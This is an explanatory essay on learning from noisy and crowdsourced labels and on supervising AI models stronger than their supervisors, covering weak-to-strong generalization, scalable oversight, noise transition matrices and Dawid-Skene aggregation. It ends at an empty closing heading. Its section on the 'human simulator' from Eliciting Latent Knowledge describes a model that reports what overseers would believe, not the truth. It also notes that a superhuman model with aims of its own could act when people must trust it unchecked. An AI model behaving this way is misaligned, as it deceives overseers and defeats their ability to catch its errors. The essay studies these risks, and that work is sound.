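# Noisy labels, crowdsourced labels and the supervision of models more capable than their supervisors

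## Supervising a model that is better than its supervisors

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, scans with a diagnosis attached, or pairs of chatbot answers with the better one indicated. The labels usually come from people, and people make mistakes. Statisticians have worked on mistaken labels since at least the 1970s and computer scientists since the 1980s, and they have developed many methods for dealing with them. The people who supply the labels ordinarily know the task better than the program does, but AI developers increasingly have to supervise models that are better at the task than the people or programs judging their work.

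Suppose an AI model writes a change to a large program, and a software engineer has to approve or reject it. The change runs to several thousand lines and touches parts of the program she has never read. The tests, which the same model wrote, all pass. She reads for an hour, finds nothing wrong and approves. Her approval is a label, and developers do train models on judgements of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the sort of output they rate highly. A model trained on verdicts like hers learns to write code that she approves. Whether it also learns to write correct code depends on how often, and where, her verdicts are wrong.

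Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, used a similar case to state the problem. If a superhuman model produced a million lines of very complicated code, they argued, people could not reliably judge whether it followed the user's intentions or was safe to run. The million lines, at least, are no longer hypothetical. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building a product without writing any of its code by hand, and InfoQ (2026) puts the result at roughly a million lines. Reviewers elsewhere are feeling the strain. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that at Meta the number of significant lines per change rose by 106% in a year, while the share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that Kerner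 (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review the code those same agents had written. (A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey.)

Are the existing tools for learning from bad labels enough for a case like the engineer's? What else can we use where they fall short?

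The *ground truth* for an item is its correct label, whether or not anyone can find it out. For the engineer's change, it is the answer to the question she could not settle in an hour. The *supervisor* is the person or model whose labels or judgements are used in training or testing, and the *student* is the model that learns from the supervisor's labels. One kind of supervisor is an *LLM judge*, a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the outputs of other models, as the code-reviewing agents do. *Trusted labels*, which some papers call anchors, are labels that someone has established to be correct. There are usually few of them because each one is expensive.

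Supervisors also make different kinds of errors, and the kind matters more than the overall error rate. If the engineer clicks the wrong button once in fifty reviews, her slips are *label noise*, meaning errors that one can model as random. If she misses more bugs in long changes than in short ones, the noise is *instance-dependent*, meaning the chance of an error depends on the particular item and not only on its true class. If she always approves a certain insecure way of storing passwords because nobody told her it was insecure, she makes a *systematic error*, which follows a pattern in the items, so a student can learn to reproduce it. If her colleagues have the same gap in their training, it is also a *shared error*, and asking three of them for a second opinion will not help. The research group EleutherAI explains that the student would ideally learn the intended task and ignore the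 flaws in its labels, but when those flaws follow a pattern, it can fit the labels better by learning the flaws too.

### Three older literatures

The study of learning from noisy labels, at least within learning theory, began with Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*; Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with the first work on random label noise there. Their running example is a customs officer who is learning to recognise smugglers on sight. During training the officer searches every traveller and records the result. Now and then a search misses a stash, or an innocent traveller takes the blame for something that another person hid in his luggage. Angluin and Laird model these mistakes as coin flips. With some probability η, below one half, the recorded label is the reverse of the true one, independently for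 each traveller. (At exactly one half the labels would carry no information at all.)

The remedy is to pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of them. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers disagrees with a share

η + d(1 − 2η),

which is always larger. With 20% noise, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong about one traveller in ten disagrees with 26%. Given enough travellers, the difference shows. So a student can end up more accurate than the labels it learned from, and there is nothing mysterious about it.

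But the argument assumes that the searchers' mistakes have nothing to do with the traveller. Suppose the searchers never open violin cases and otherwise make no mistakes. The rule that disagrees least with their labels then lets smugglers with violin cases through, and more data only favours that rule more strongly. Angluin and Laird recognised that their noise was mild. They contrast it with Leslie Valiant's 1985 model, in which an adversary chooses the errors to do the most damage and learning is possible only if the error rate is small. An overstretched code reviewer's mistakes are neither purely random nor chosen to do the most damage.

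When several supervisors label the same item, they may disagree. *Label aggregation* combines their labels into one estimate of the item's true label. Its founding paper, Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), deals with errors made by observers who compile patient records. If we knew the truth about each patient, we could work out how reliable each observer was, and if we knew how reliable each observer was, we could weigh their reports and make a good guess at the truth. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate both together, without the true answers. For each observer, they estimate a *confusion matrix*, a table that gives, for each true class, how often the observer reports each label. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between a doctor who overlooks a condition in a third of the patients who have it but never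 reports it where it is absent, and a doctor who never overlooks it but often reports it where it is absent.

Estimating the truth from observers' labels alone relies on patterns of agreement, and agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the observers do not tend to make the same mistakes. Five doctors who learned the same wrong sign from the same textbook will agree closely. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data, together with the assumptions, would determine it. Without some assumption about how observers' errors relate, the truth behind a set of unanimous labels is not identifiable, because the labels would be the same whether the observers were all correct or all wrong in the same way.

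The most recent of the three literatures, *programmatic weak supervision*, replaces the labellers with many cheap, fallible rules or models and combines their votes. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Data Programming*. A user writes a handful of short programs, called labelling functions, each of which votes on some items and abstains on the rest. In a spam filter, an example from *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022), one function might vote "spam" if an email asks for a money transfer, and another "not spam" if the sender is in the user's contacts. Ratner and colleagues' own example is a program that extracts from scientific papers which genes cause which diseases. One function looks up each pair in an existing database, which is accurate but covers few pairs; another applies a rough heuristic that covers many more but is wrong more often. Software then estimates each function's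 accuracy without access to ground truth and turns the votes into training labels. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built a complete system around this method in *Snorkel*. The functions can also be language models, as in *Language Models in the Loop* (2022).

In its simplest form, where the functions err independently of one another given the true class, the 2016 model is equivalent to the basic model of crowdsourcing, an equivalence noted in its paper. Users can also declare that two functions resemble each other or that one corrects the other, relationships one would not expect to specify for a crowd of strangers. The model's guarantees rest on a further assumption: once one knows how all the functions voted on an item, the item's other features give no more information about its true label. If that holds, a student that sees only those features cannot beat the best possible combination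 of the votes. The assumption may be a tolerable simplification for a spam filter, but it is plainly false for a student that understands the task better than any of its supervisors, and the hope of surpassing the supervisors depends on its being false.

### Two newer programmes

In *Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization*, Ansh describes two approaches to supervising a model that is more capable than its supervisors. The first is to strengthen the supervision until the supervisor is again more capable than the model and ordinary machine learning applies. The second is to leave the supervision weak and try to make the model generalise correctly from it.

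*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when a student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. The reason to expect this is that developers now pretrain language models to predict huge quantities of text before fine-tuning them, which is a much shorter round of training on a particular task. The student may know a great deal before it sees the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues reason that a model that can write complicated code should have some idea whether that code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to make clear which task is intended, not teach the student how to do it. However, a capable student may also be good at predicting what the supervisor would say, including when the supervisor would be wrong, and training on the labels rewards that answer at least as well as the true one.

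Burns and colleagues could not test this on superhuman models, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on ground-truth labels, had it label new items, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels.

*Scalable oversight* aims to improve the labels instead. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, rewards or critiques, in a way that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. It cites a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and co-authors for the idea. For the engineer, scalable oversight might mean a second model that points out suspicious passages, or a way to break the change into pieces small enough to check. It might also mean two models that argue opposite sides in front of her, a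 method called debate, which *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studies. The engineer can at least read code, but *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) considers users who describe the software they want in ordinary language and can neither specify it fully nor verify the result.

Some writers apply "scalable oversight" to the whole problem of supervising stronger models, which would include weak-to-strong generalization. The term is more useful in a narrower sense, for methods that help supervisors judge work they could not judge reliably unaided. Scalable oversight is meant to stop the engineer from approving a flawed change, whereas weak-to-strong generalization is meant to keep the student from learning her mistake once the approval is in the training data. A developer can do both, and *Combining weak-to-strong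 generalization with scalable oversight* sketches several ways, such as collecting people's preferences with AI assistance and then training a strong model to generalize from them.

Burns and colleagues describe their problem as a special type of weakly supervised learning, in which models train on unreliable labels, and relate it closely to the literature on noisy labels. But they note that a weak supervisor's errors are instance-dependent, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. The errors also bias the labels, and while most research on biased data concerns known biases, such as poor performance on a minority group, here nobody knows the bias in advance. Training a student on a teacher's labels is also an old technique, but the student is seldom much more capable than the teacher. In the earlier studies they found where the student was at least as capable, it started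 from random weights, without pretraining, and had ground-truth labels to learn from. They still expect many methods to carry over from semi-supervised learning, where only part of the data has labels, and from domain adaptation, where a model trains on one kind of data for use on another.

In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) define "superalignment", OpenAI's word for aligning superhuman models, as learning from noisy-labelled data when the task is too complex for human experts to annotate and the model is stronger than those experts. They add that the noise in a language model's training data may be in a single word, a passage or a whole response, a complication that yes-or-no labels don't have. Calling the supervisors' errors "noise" risks assuming an answer to the main question, because the word suggests errors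 that average out with enough data, and the engineer's blind spot about passwords will not.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues needed a number for how far a student gets beyond its supervisor. They compare three performances on the same test: the supervisor's, that of the student trained on the supervisor's labels, and that of the same student model trained on ground truth, which serves as a ceiling. *Performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

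PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, a student trained on the supervisor's labels gets 75%, and the same student model trained on ground truth gets 80%. Then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 15/20 = 0.75. A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the model trained on ground truth scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

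PGR is a ratio, so it leaves out the sizes of the gaps it compares. A supervisor at 60%, a student at 61.5% and a ceiling of 62% also give 0.75, though the student is barely better than its supervisor. In the first example, the student still gets a quarter of the items wrong, and PGR does not show which ones. A PGR of 0.75 is little reassurance if they are the dangerous code changes. Computing PGR also requires ground truth, both to train the ceiling model and to score the supervisor, student and ceiling. Burns and colleagues had ground truth because they chose tasks with known answers, and they acknowledge that nobody will have it for tasks that humans cannot evaluate.

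### Who can find out the truth

How well any of these methods can work depends on whether anyone can establish the correct label. Ansh divides tasks into those people can do themselves, those they cannot do but can evaluate, and those they can neither do nor evaluate. For supervision, how much effort checking takes and which tasks it can cover matter more than who can do the work, so the division is slightly different.

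The most favourable situation is one where the truth can be checked at a cost. A security firm could spend three weeks on the engineer's change and settle the matter. Her company cannot afford that for every change, but it can for fifty drawn at random. Those fifty trusted labels will give a fair but rough estimate of how often she approves bad code. Most experiments on supervising stronger models are set up this way, whatever situation they are meant to shed light on, because researchers need an answer key to know whether a method worked. Burns and colleagues had an answer key but withheld it from the student. In the "sandwiching" experiments that Bowman and colleagues propose, non-experts supervise a model without expert help, and experts assess the outcome only at the end.

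The problem is worse when the truth can be checked only on easier items. Suppose the firm can vouch for changes of a few hundred lines but not for the longest ones, however much it spends. It then cannot get trusted labels for a random sample of all changes, only for the easier ones, and a good record on those may be poor evidence about the rest. Burns and colleagues use the term easy-to-hard generalization for the hope that a student trained on items people can label reliably will also manage the harder ones. They note that this is a different statistical problem from noisy labels, because the labels are right but the selection of items is misleading.

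Ansh objects to the word "easier". What people can check depends partly on how much work has gone into a subject, and secure cryptography may be just as hard as AI safety research but much better understood. If so, reliable labels could exist for equally hard items in a neighbouring field, and the student would have to generalise from one subject to another rather than from easy items to hard ones. Ansh's intuition is that generalising across subjects would be easier.

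Some items have answers that nobody can check, however large the budget. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes relying on a student for such items as a "leap of faith on generalization". It adds that a superhuman model would probably understand when people were taking this leap, so a model with aims of its own would have a natural moment to act on them. People can gather only indirect evidence about these items, by putting the same question to the model in different forms or comparing its verdict on a whole program with its verdicts on the parts. A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but agreement proves much less because a model can be consistently wrong.

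## Describing the supervisors' errors

To correct for a supervisor's mistakes, a developer first needs a description of them. The usual one is a confusion matrix like Dawid and Skene's, except that it may change from item to item. Write x for an item, y for its true label and ỹ for the label the supervisor gives it. The *noise transition matrix* T(x) then has the entries

T_ij(x) = P(ỹ = j | y = i, x),

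each of which is the probability that the supervisor answers j about item x when the truth is i. With no restriction on T(x), this description fits every possible set of labels and so predicts nothing. Three ways of restricting it have become standard. The tighter the restriction, the easier it is to recover the truth, and the less the imagined supervisor resembles a person.

### Uniform noise

Under uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, every item has the same chance ε of a wrong label, and all the wrong classes are equally likely. With K classes,

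T_ii = 1 − ε, and T_ij = ε / (K − 1) for every other class j.

Angluin and Laird's customs searches are the two-class case. Nobody needs to know ε here, or correct for it, as long as it is below (K − 1)/K. The correct label is then still more likely than any single wrong one, so the rule that best predicts the noisy labels also best predicts the true ones. With ten classes, 80% of the labels can be wrong, because the correct class still appears 20% of the time and each wrong class only about 9%. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, call this property immunity. They tested it by flipping labels at random in a standard set of handwritten digits and training a small network without correcting for the noise. Accuracy stayed close to the best achievable until about 90% of the labels were wrong, and then it collapsed.

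Zhu and colleagues also worked out how much of the uniformity is necessary. If an item's features fully determine its true class, immunity holds exactly when the correct label is the most likely label for every item. (If the features leave some doubt about the class, immunity in every task requires errors to spread evenly over the wrong classes, although the error rate may still vary between items.) The engineer can therefore make more mistakes on long changes than on short ones without lasting harm, provided that she is more likely to be right than wrong about each change. An average accuracy of 95% does not guarantee this, because she could be right about nearly everything else and consistently wrong about password storage.

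### Class-conditional noise

The next model lets some confusions be commoner than others, so that a labeller may take trucks for cars more often than for frogs. But it keeps T the same for every item of a class:

P(ỹ = j | y = i, x) = T_ij for all x.

This assumption means that the probability of an item getting a particular label depends only on its true class. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still describes it as the standard assumption and adds that it has worked in practice even where the noise may vary between items.

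Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of sound changes and 40% of flawed ones. If a share p of some type of change is sound, she approves a share

q = 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p).

If she approves 73% of them, then p = (0.73 − 0.40)/0.55, or 60%. The same calculation works with any number of classes if we know T and can invert it, and "loss correction" methods build it into training. Without this correction, a student can learn to approve changes that are usually flawed. If only 30% of the changes of some type are sound, the reviewer still approves 56.5% of them, so a student that predicts her most likely verdict approves them all.

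If T is unknown, the same approval rates can have more than one explanation. Rates of 73% and 56.5% fit our lenient reviewer if 60% and 30% of the changes are sound, but they fit a flawless reviewer equally well if 73% and 56.5% are sound. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) points out that, in general, many pairs of matrix and truth produce the same noisy labels, and *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) calls the model "fundamentally unidentifiable" without further structure.

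One solution is to assume that there are anchor points, items that certainly belong to a particular class. *Dual T* (2020) describes this assumption as widely adopted. If some type of change is always flawed, the share of those changes that the reviewer approves is her error rate on flawed changes, and the rest of the calculation follows. Trusted labels would serve the same purpose. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) makes two weaker assumptions. The first is that most labels are correct on average, which rules out the explanation that the reviewer has everything backwards. The second, mutual irreducibility, is that neither class's distribution is a mixture of the other class's distribution and something else.

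### Instance-dependent noise

The problem is much worse when T(x) may differ for every item, because the labels for one item then place no limit on the errors in another. If the engineer approves every change that stores passwords in a certain way, her labels are the same whether the method is safe or she always misses the danger, and collecting more of them would not help. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) expresses this algebraically by splitting T(x) into a product of two matrices. The data do not show whether one of the factors belongs to the supervisor's errors or to the truth.

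More labels for the *same* item can help. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (2023) showed that in the general case one needs several noisy labels per item, and *InstanT* (2023) restates the result as a theorem that three informative, independent labels are necessary and sufficient. With two classes, three labels are needed because there are three unknowns, namely the probability that the item is truly positive and the supervisor's error rate on each class. One label per item gives only how often labels are positive. A second adds how often two labels are both positive, and a third adds how often all three are. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) finds that without further assumptions C classes require at least 2C − 1 labels per item, which is three for two classes and nineteen for ten.

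Even with enough labels, two opposite solutions fit the data equally well. If 90% of verdicts on an item are "approve", the item may be sound and the reviewers 90% accurate on it, or it may be flawed and the reviewers 90% wrong. We can choose between these only by assuming that the reviewers are right more often than not about that item, and this assumption fails where they have a blind spot. The labels also have to be independent, which they may not be if the reviewers had the same training.

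Other methods add assumptions about the structure of the errors instead of adding labels. *MIND* (2026) assumes that a model's errors come in a limited number of modes, each with its own fixed matrix, and that the item determines the mode. It proves that the matrices are then identifiable, provided that regions of the model's internal representation serve as anchor points. This is a reasonable way to describe a reviewer who is careless in one situation and ignorant in another. But the noisy labels alone cannot justify the extra assumption, so it needs other grounds.

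How much damage is unavoidable? Zhu and colleagues answer with a measure called relative signal strength. For a yes-or-no task, let η(x) be the probability that the true answer is yes and η̃(x) the probability that the label is yes. The relative signal strength of item x is

(η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½), or zero if that is negative.

If the true answer is certainly yes and 80% of labels would be yes, the strength is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If only 20% would be yes, the strength is zero. Suppose the strength exceeds some positive level on all but a share u of the items. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a student with only noisy labels has an error rate at least u/2 higher than that of the best possible rule, however many labels it has. Guessing at random on the remaining items would achieve this u/2 if those items could be identified. A student that ignores the noise has an error rate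 at most about u higher, once it has enough data.

This near-match is the reason for the paper's subtitle, "Ignorance Is Bliss". Ignoring the noise is nearly optimal because no other method can do much better, but the results can still be poor. Suppose the supervisor is itself a model that always gives the same answer to the same item. Wherever it is wrong, it is wrong every time, so the signal strength there is zero and u is its error rate. The theorem then guarantees a student no more than its supervisor's accuracy. If the student does better, the improvement must come from something these models of label noise leave out, such as what the student learned in pretraining.

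### What real labels look like

Most experiments on noisy labels take a clean dataset and corrupt it artificially. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with known correct labels. Three workers labelled each image. Individual workers' labels were wrong 17–18% of the time, and taking the majority vote reduced this to 9%. Wei and colleagues also compiled a deliberately bad set by choosing a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, which made 40% of its labels wrong. Their figures imply that all three workers gave the same wrong answer for about one image in 200. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they collected one label per image, and 40% were wrong. The new datasets are together called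 CIFAR-N.

Workers confused trucks with cars, and snakes with worms, much more often than other pairs. They also tended to choose "car" over "truck" and "horse" over "deer". Some answers counted as errors were arguably correct. For example, several pictures of a man holding up a flatfish are officially labelled "flatfish", but workers tended to label them "man".

A class-conditional matrix could describe the mistakes between trucks and cars, so Wei and colleagues tested whether the errors also depended on the image. They sorted each class into five clusters of similar images. Under class-conditional noise, all five clusters of deer should show the same pattern of mistakes, apart from chance. The patterns differed, and a difference that large would arise by chance with a probability of about 10⁻³⁶. Wei and colleagues also generated artificial errors with the same average matrix as the human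 ones. A network with standard training did 4 to 6 percentage points better with the artificial errors than with the human ones, and the gap was 9 points for the deliberately bad set. Some methods designed for noisy labels closed nearly all of this gap. On CIFAR-100, the gap was small and sometimes reversed.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, found more direct evidence that a student can learn real errors. They used Clothing1M, a set of a million photographs of clothes in 14 classes, many of them wrongly labelled. They trained a network on half of the noisy labels and asked it to predict the other half. If the noise were class-conditional, even someone who knew the true class of every photograph could do no better than guess the most common label for that class, and would be wrong at least 38% of the time. The network was wrong 16% of the time, because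 it had learned which photographs would be mislabelled and which wrong labels they would get. Chen and colleagues also point out that even removing every wrong label would leave an unrepresentative set, because the confusing items would be missing.

Even when errors depend on the item, the most likely label can still be right for nearly every item. Zhu and colleagues estimate that in the deliberately bad version of CIFAR-10, with 40% of labels wrong, the most likely label is wrong for no more than about 4% of images. They trained a simple classifier on the noisy labels, using image features from DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels, and made no allowance for noise. After training on the bad set, the classifier got 95.7% of test images right. On CIFAR-100 with human labels it got 83.2%, against 73.8% for the best earlier method in their comparison. But almost anyone can tell a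 frog from a truck in a clear picture. I would not expect a figure as low as 4% from reviewers of code they cannot follow, because more of their mistakes probably come from misunderstanding than from haste or unclear material.

### Two ways to be 70% accurate

Suppose the labels for a yes-or-no task are 70% accurate and the errors are random. The true rule then agrees with 70% of the labels. By Angluin and Laird's formula, a rule that misjudges a share d of the items agrees with only 70% − 0.4d of the labels, so no learnable rule agrees with more of them than the true one. A large network could memorise the training labels, including the errors, but that would not help it predict the supervisor's errors on new items.

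Suppose instead that 30% of the changes an engineer reviews store passwords insecurely, and that she approves all of these but judges everything else correctly. Her labels are again 70% accurate, and a student that followed the true rule would again match 70% of them. But a student that imitated her, including this error, would match all of her labels while being right about 70% of the changes. Training that rewards agreement with her labels therefore favours the imitator by 30 percentage points, and more data only makes that advantage clearer.

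Real supervisors probably make both kinds of error. Say the blind spot covers 10% of the changes, and random slips on the others spoil a further 20% of the labels. The rule that fits best then ignores the slips and keeps the blind spot:

| Errors in the labels | Labels the true rule matches | Labels the best-fitting rule matches | Items the best-fitting rule gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% random | 70% | 70% | 100% |
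| 20% random, 10% systematic | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 30% systematic | 70% | 100% | 70% |

In the middle row the student scores 20 points higher than its supervisor, and its PGR is 0.67 with a ceiling of 100%. That PGR looks like a success even though the student has learned all of the supervisor's systematic errors.

Burns and colleagues ran experiments very close to this example in an appendix to their paper. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student hardly improved on the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were correct. When they instead trained the student on true labels, with enough flipped at random to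 match the supervisor's overall accuracy, the student was far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the answers of a supervisor that the student could imitate, the student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips, as in the middle row.

They then tried other error patterns on their language tasks, keeping the share of wrong labels the same. They put the errors on random items, on the longest or shortest questions, on the items where a strong model trained on ground truth was least confident, or on those it got right with the most confidence. Generalization varied widely across these patterns. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With a weak model's own errors, students often improved at first and then began to learn the mistakes. This happened much faster when the errors fell on the longest questions.

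In the last experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The student could fit its training labels perfectly by repeating that answer, and it more or less learned to do so. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. An extra training term that rewards confident answers, even against the supervisor, had reached about 0.8 on the original tasks but managed only 0.046 here. A model that is good at predicting people could work out the supervisor's answer even when, as in real supervision, the question doesn't include it.

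### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and people choose actions whose forecast video looks good. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the trick somewhere in its internal state. So the owners train a second part, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers for simple cases where they are confident of what happened.

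Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor's state implies about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. They give the same answers on the simple cases, but when the diamond is gone and the video still shows it, the translator reports that it is gone and the simulator reports that it is there.

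If the people make even one mistake in the training answers, the simulator copies it and fits the data better than the translator does. Christiano and colleagues write that the method therefore requires, in one sense, "zero systematic error". But they think some errors would be tolerable if training had a built-in preference for the translator. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough to learn the translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm. They also suggest penalising only answers that a person finds unambiguously worse than an alternative, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken.

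The human simulator depends on a failure of the class-conditional assumption. If two vaults are both empty, but the camera shows a bare pedestal in one and a convincing fake in the other, people will answer correctly about the first and wrongly about the second. Their labels therefore depend on the item and not only on its true class, which is the same for both vaults. The second vault also violates the weaker condition that Zhu and colleagues found sufficient, because its most likely label is wrong.

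The problem would remain even if the training labels were flawless, and Christiano and colleagues regard this as the more fundamental obstacle. If people answer only the questions they can get right, the labels contain no noise, but the two reporters still fit the data equally well. This is the easy-to-hard problem. All three noise models assume that the training items come from the same distribution as later ones, and here they do not.

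Rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state is another way to try to favour the translator, but it can fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample. A human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories a person would find consistent with the video, then answer according to that story. Its answers would vary as much as the reward required without revealing where the diamond was.

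## Combining the labels of several supervisors

Suppose the engineer's company asks several people to review each change. The simplest way to combine their verdicts is a majority vote. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. All three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³), and exactly two are right in 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With nine such reviewers, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

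The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters on a yes-or-no question err independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. When each voter is wrong more often than not, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. For example, three reviewers who are each right only 40% of the time have a majority that is right 35.2% of the time.

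### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts a careless reviewer as much as a careful one. If errors are independent and a reviewer is right with probability p on sound and flawed changes alike, the best rule gives her vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). This weight is 2.20 for a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, and zero for one who is right 50% of the time. A 90% reviewer therefore outvotes two 70% reviewers but not three.

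Usually nobody knows these accuracies. Dawid and Skene's method estimates them from the votes with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the reviewers. Take five reviewers and five changes, where 1 means "approve":

| Change | A | B | C | D | E | Share approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
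| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

1. Use the share of approvals as a first guess at the probability that each change is sound. Adding these up gives 2.4 sound changes and 2.6 flawed ones.
2. Estimate each reviewer's confusion matrix from these fractional counts. Reviewer A approved changes 1, 2 and 5, which together count as 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.0 sound changes and 1.0 flawed one. So A approves 2.0/2.4 = 83% of sound changes and 1.0/2.6 = 38% of flawed ones. B has the same figures, and C has 67% and 15%. D and E approve 42% of sound changes and 38% of flawed ones, so their votes carry almost no information.
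3. Recompute the probability that each change is sound, by multiplying the share of sound changes by the probability of each vote. For change 5, "sound" gets 0.48 × 0.833 × 0.833 × 0.333 × 0.583 × 0.583 = 0.038, and "flawed" gets 0.52 × 0.385 × 0.385 × 0.846 × 0.615 × 0.615 = 0.025. The probability that it is sound rises from 0.4 to about 0.6.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. The probability for change 5 is 0.88 after the second round and above 0.99 after the third.

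The majority rejected change 5, and the algorithm approves it. A and B agree with C on the other four changes, while D and E vote almost at random, so the algorithm discounts the two votes that gave "reject" its majority. (Near-certainty is far more than 25 votes can justify. With so few items, the estimates of the reviewers are themselves shaky.)

But suppose change 5 stores passwords insecurely, and A and B never learned that the method was insecure. The votes would be the same, but the majority would have been right, and the algorithm would have confidently replaced its correct verdict with a wrong one.

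### What later models add

Several successors describe the labellers or the items in more detail. GLAD (2009) gives every item a difficulty, so a good reviewer loses less credit for missing an obscure bug than for missing an obvious one. MACE (2013) separates labellers who know the answer from those who click at random. Raykar and colleagues' 2010 model trains a classifier while estimating the labellers' reliability, so an item's features also count as evidence about its label.

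Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, note that this literature typically keeps the original's assumption of *conditional independence*. Under this assumption, one labeller's vote gives no further information about another's once we fix the truth and whatever else the model includes, such as the item's difficulty. Because GLAD includes difficulty, it allows for changes on which every reviewer does badly. But in GLAD a competent reviewer's accuracy never falls below chance, so the model cannot represent changes that most competent reviewers get wrong in the same way.

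Data programming replaces the reviewers with labelling functions, and its simplest form makes the same assumption. A small calculation shows what the assumption buys. Suppose sound and flawed changes are equally common, and three judges with independent errors are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on both kinds. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

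The first and second judges agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. Those rates are visible without any ground truth, and they give three equations for three unknown accuracies. For the first judge, (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so p₁ is 90%. (The other root, 10%, is the solution in which everyone has the truth backwards.)

If the second and third judges share some of their mistakes, so that they agree 80% of the time instead of 62%, and nothing else changes, the same equations estimate the three judges' accuracies at 75%, 97% and 82%. The first judge, who is the most accurate, gets the lowest estimate because the calculation counts all agreement as a sign of accuracy.

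*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) cites two comparisons of these methods with a majority vote from the crowdsourcing years. Paun and colleagues (2018) found that the methods tie with a majority vote when the labellers are about equally reliable, and Zheng and colleagues (2017) found that they need many overlapping labels to estimate reliability stably. Results with AI judges are more erratic. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on the verdicts of 11 to 20 small language models on six datasets. The method beat the majority vote on three datasets, by 3 to 10 percentage points, and lost on the other three, two of them by 15 points.

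### How many votes a panel is worth

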